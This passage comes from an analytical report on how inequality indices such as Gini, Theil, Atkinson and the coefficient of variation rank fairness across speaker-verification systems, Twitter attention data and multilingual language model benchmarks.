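| ECAPA | 1.79% | 0.959 | 10.3 | 0.431 |
| ResNetSE34V2 | 1.88% | 0.940 | undefined | 0.511 |
| ResNetSE34L | 3.01% | 0.937 | 24.1 | 0.369 |

Each measure ranks a different system as the fairest. GARBE ranks ResNetSE34L as the fairest, while both of the other measures rank it as the least fair. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate ranks the five systems in the same order as their accuracy, so an evaluator who used it would find no trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

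ResNetSE34L has the widest range of false non-match rates, from 0.09 per cent for Indian speakers to 8.11 per cent for German speakers. Its average rate is also higher than that of ERes2Net, at 3.0 per cent compared with 1.2 per cent. Because GARBE divides by a system's average rate, a system that makes many errors for most groups can appear fairer than one that makes few.

These three measures differ in several ways, so to isolate the choice of index, the next table shows the Gini, Theil and Atkinson indices of the false non-match rates alone. The last column shows the Gini index of the matching success rates, the share of same-speaker comparisons that the system gets right.

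| System | Gini of errors | Theil of errors | Atkinson of errors, aversion 2 | Gini of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERes2Net | 0.454 | 0.357 | 0.685 | 0.0056 |
| CAM++ | 0.541 | 0.521 | 0.779 | 0.0075 |
| ECAPA | 0.525 | 0.488 | 0.672 | 0.0096 |
| ResNetSE34V2 | 0.460 | 0.389 | 1 | 0.0088 |
| ResNetSE34L | 0.366 | 0.252 | 0.788 | 0.0113 |

The Gini and Theil indices rank the systems identically when applied to error rates. The coefficient of variation reverses that order for one of the ten pairs of systems, CAM++ and ECAPA. The Atkinson index, which gives priority to the best-served speakers when the scores are error rates, reverses it for six. ResNetSE34V2 gets the maximum Atkinson value of 1 because it made no false non-matches for Indian speakers. A single one would have lowered the value to 0.83, so the index is not a sound basis for choosing a voice recognition system here.

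The Gini, Theil and Atkinson indices all rank the five systems in the same order when computed on success rates, so an evaluator who measures success can use any of the three to compare these systems. But the Gini of errors orders six of the ten pairs differently, and ResNetSE34L is the most equal system by one measure and the least equal by the other.

### Attention on Twitter

Two studies of Twitter (now X) found more agreement between indices, although they measured an outcome much closer to income than to accuracy. *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics* (Lazovich, Belli and colleagues, 2021) counted how often people viewed, liked, shared or otherwise responded to posts that more than 100 million authors wrote in August 2021. It compared six types of response using the Gini index, the Atkinson index, the share of responses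 that went to the top 1 per cent of authors, and several other measures.

The measures mostly ranked the six types of response in the same order, even though some of the Lorenz curves crossed. Clicks on an author's profile were the least concentrated, and posts quoting the author were the most concentrated. Every type had a Gini above 0.95, and the top 1 per cent of authors received more than 70 per cent of the total. Ratios between the top and bottom of the distribution worked only for views, because the bottom fifth of authors received none of the other responses.

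Lazovich and colleagues also judged the measures by eight criteria:

- The result doesn't depend on the size of the population.
- It is scale-invariant.
- Evaluators can adjust which part of the distribution it emphasises.
- They can calculate it from results for subgroups.
- It describes an identifiable part of the population.
- Non-experts can understand it.
- It is stable when researchers resample the data.
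- It differs clearly between unequal distributions.

The share held by the top few per cent met every criterion except the one about subgroups. The Gini and Atkinson indices were stable, but the researchers rated them hard to understand. They credited both with subgroup decomposability and wrongly described the Atkinson index as additively decomposable.

The transfer principle is not among the eight criteria, and the winning measure, the top 1 per cent's share, doesn't satisfy its strict version. That share stays the same however much attention moves between authors in the other 99 per cent. This measure suits a platform where a few accounts dominate, but it would miss most of the changes that matter to ordinary authors.

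The top 1 per cent's share would be almost useless for measuring inequality in accuracy, because accuracy has a ceiling. If a model's average accuracy is 0.80, the best-served 1 per cent of people can hold at most 1.25 per cent of the total. Attention is more like income, because one author can receive an enormous amount of it and, since readers have limited time, often gains it at the expense of others. The agreement found on Twitter is therefore weak evidence of how indices will rank language models.

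The second study tested whether an index that ignores group membership can replace a comparison of groups when a platform doesn't know its users' race or age. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024) first showed why this could fail, using an example of six people in two groups. Swapping the resources of two people in different groups eliminates the gap between the group averages but leaves the Gini at 0.25. Transfers within each group lower the Gini to 0.21 but leave the gap unchanged.

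They then examined likes and shares of posts by 174,600 American users whose accounts researchers had linked to voter records. For each day of 2021, they calculated the Gini, the top 1 per cent's share and two measures of the differences between groups. The first measure was the average distance of the groups' means from their overall mean, and the second was one minus the ratio of the lowest group mean to the highest. The Gini and the top 1 per cent's share both tended to be higher on days when the first measure was higher, with rank correlations of up to 0.61 for groups defined by a single characteristic and 0.78 for groups defined by a combination, such as race and gender. Their correlations with the second measure were weaker.

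Ghosh and colleagues interpret this as a difference between average and worst-case gaps. But their average distance is also an absolute measure, while their ratio is relative. On a day when all groups receive twice as many likes, the average distance doubles and the ratio stays the same. If busy days also have more viral posts, the Gini and the average distance would rise together even if no group's share changed. The study can't separate the two explanations, and it tracks one platform over time, so it doesn't establish that a recommendation algorithm with a lower Gini would treat groups more equally.

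### Language models

Researchers have started to report such indices for multilingual models. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Hu, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025) uses the coefficient of variation to compare 13 models and model variants on 11 datasets, with scores from a 2023 benchmark.

Better models did not always perform more evenly across languages. Two older models, mBERT and mT5-Base, performed worse overall than GPT-4 but had lower coefficients of variation (0.19 and 0.18, against 0.23). Within OpenAI's series, however, newer models appeared to be both better and more even.

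| Model | Mean performance | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 | 1.07 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

GPT-4 serves groups more evenly than GPT-3.5 Turbo by the coefficient of variation, but less evenly by the standard deviation. This is because the coefficient of variation divides the standard deviation by the mean, and the mean rose proportionally more. Such disagreements were uncommon in the study, where the two indices ranked six of the 78 pairs of models in opposite orders.

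The choice of benefit score probably affects verdicts more than the choice of index does. Hu and colleagues divided each score by the score a typical model would get on the same task in the same language, to correct for datasets that differ in difficulty and cover different languages. After this correction, Haitian Creole, which appeared in only one dataset, an easy one, fell from 10th to 34th in their ranking of languages by how well models serve them.

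But the same division removes inequalities that all models share. A typical model would score about 78 in English and 23 in Wolof. A model with exactly those scores gets a ratio of 1 in both languages, so it appears perfectly even, although the Gini of its raw scores is 0.27. Hu and colleagues chose this deliberately because they think a fair model lets each language reach the level current resources allow. A Wolof speaker might reasonably prefer a definition that counts the lack of resources as part of the problem.

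*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) reports results that allow the indices to be compared on plain accuracy. It tested open models on the same school-level arithmetic problems in 15 languages, with 2,000 variants per language. The next table compares two of these models, weighting each language equally. Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode off, averaged 80.6 per cent. OLMo 2 13B, which was trained on mostly English text, averaged 43.9 per cent.

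| Index | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy, OLMo 2 13B | Error, Qwen3-4B | Error, OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.056 | 0.304 | 0.233 | 0.238 |
| Theil | 0.007 | 0.168 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| Atkinson, aversion 2 | 0.015 | 0.551 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.111 | 0.534 | 0.463 | 0.418 |

OLMo's accuracy is far more unequal than Qwen's on every index. It ranges from 2.9 per cent in Marathi to 82.9 per cent in English, while Qwen's ranges from 56.7 per cent in Icelandic to 92.8 per cent in English. Qwen's Lorenz curve is above OLMo's throughout, so OLMo is more unequal on any relative index that obeys the transfer principle. The standard deviation is also higher for OLMo, at 23.5 percentage points against 9.0 for Qwen.

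When inequality is measured on error rates, the two models' Lorenz curves cross and the indices disagree. The Gini and Atkinson indices still rate OLMo as more unequal, but the Theil index and the coefficient of variation, which respond more to unusually high values, rate Qwen as more unequal. Qwen's error rate in Icelandic is 2.2 times its average. OLMo's error rate in Marathi is only 1.7 times its average, because that average is already 56 per cent and no error rate can exceed 100 per cent.

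The Gini values for error are too close to separate the models, because a model's accuracy in one language, measured on 100 underlying problems, has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. The larger concern is that an evaluator who published only the Gini of error would report that the two models are about equally uneven, although one of them gets 97 per cent of the Marathi questions wrong.

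Some of these answers may have been marked wrong because the models didn't follow the formatting instructions. The test required the final number in a particular format and counted any answer it couldn't parse as wrong. Across all the models, 94.5 per cent of answers in German used the format, compared with 77.1 per cent in Marathi. A user who can read an answer in any format would see a smaller gap than the scores show.

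Enevoldsen and colleagues measured differences in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy, rather than using an inequality index. Replacing accuracy with error reverses the sign of a gap but doesn't change its size. The gap between the best and worst languages is 2.3 for Qwen and 5.1 for OLMo, which matches the verdict from accuracy. Larger models had smaller log-odds gaps between languages with a lot of online text and languages with little. This finding doesn't depend on dividing by a rising mean, so it is stronger evidence than the coefficient of variation that better models perform more evenly.

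*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) found less sign of such progress. It tested models on exam questions in 91 languages, both in the original and in English translation. Among open models, larger ones were more accurate on questions that need no regional knowledge, but there was no reliable evidence that the gap between English and the original languages narrowed. The best model overall, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was not the best in 36 of the 91 languages, although its deficit was statistically significant in only eight. Someone choosing a model for one of those eight languages needs each model's score in that language, which neither an average nor an inequality index provides.
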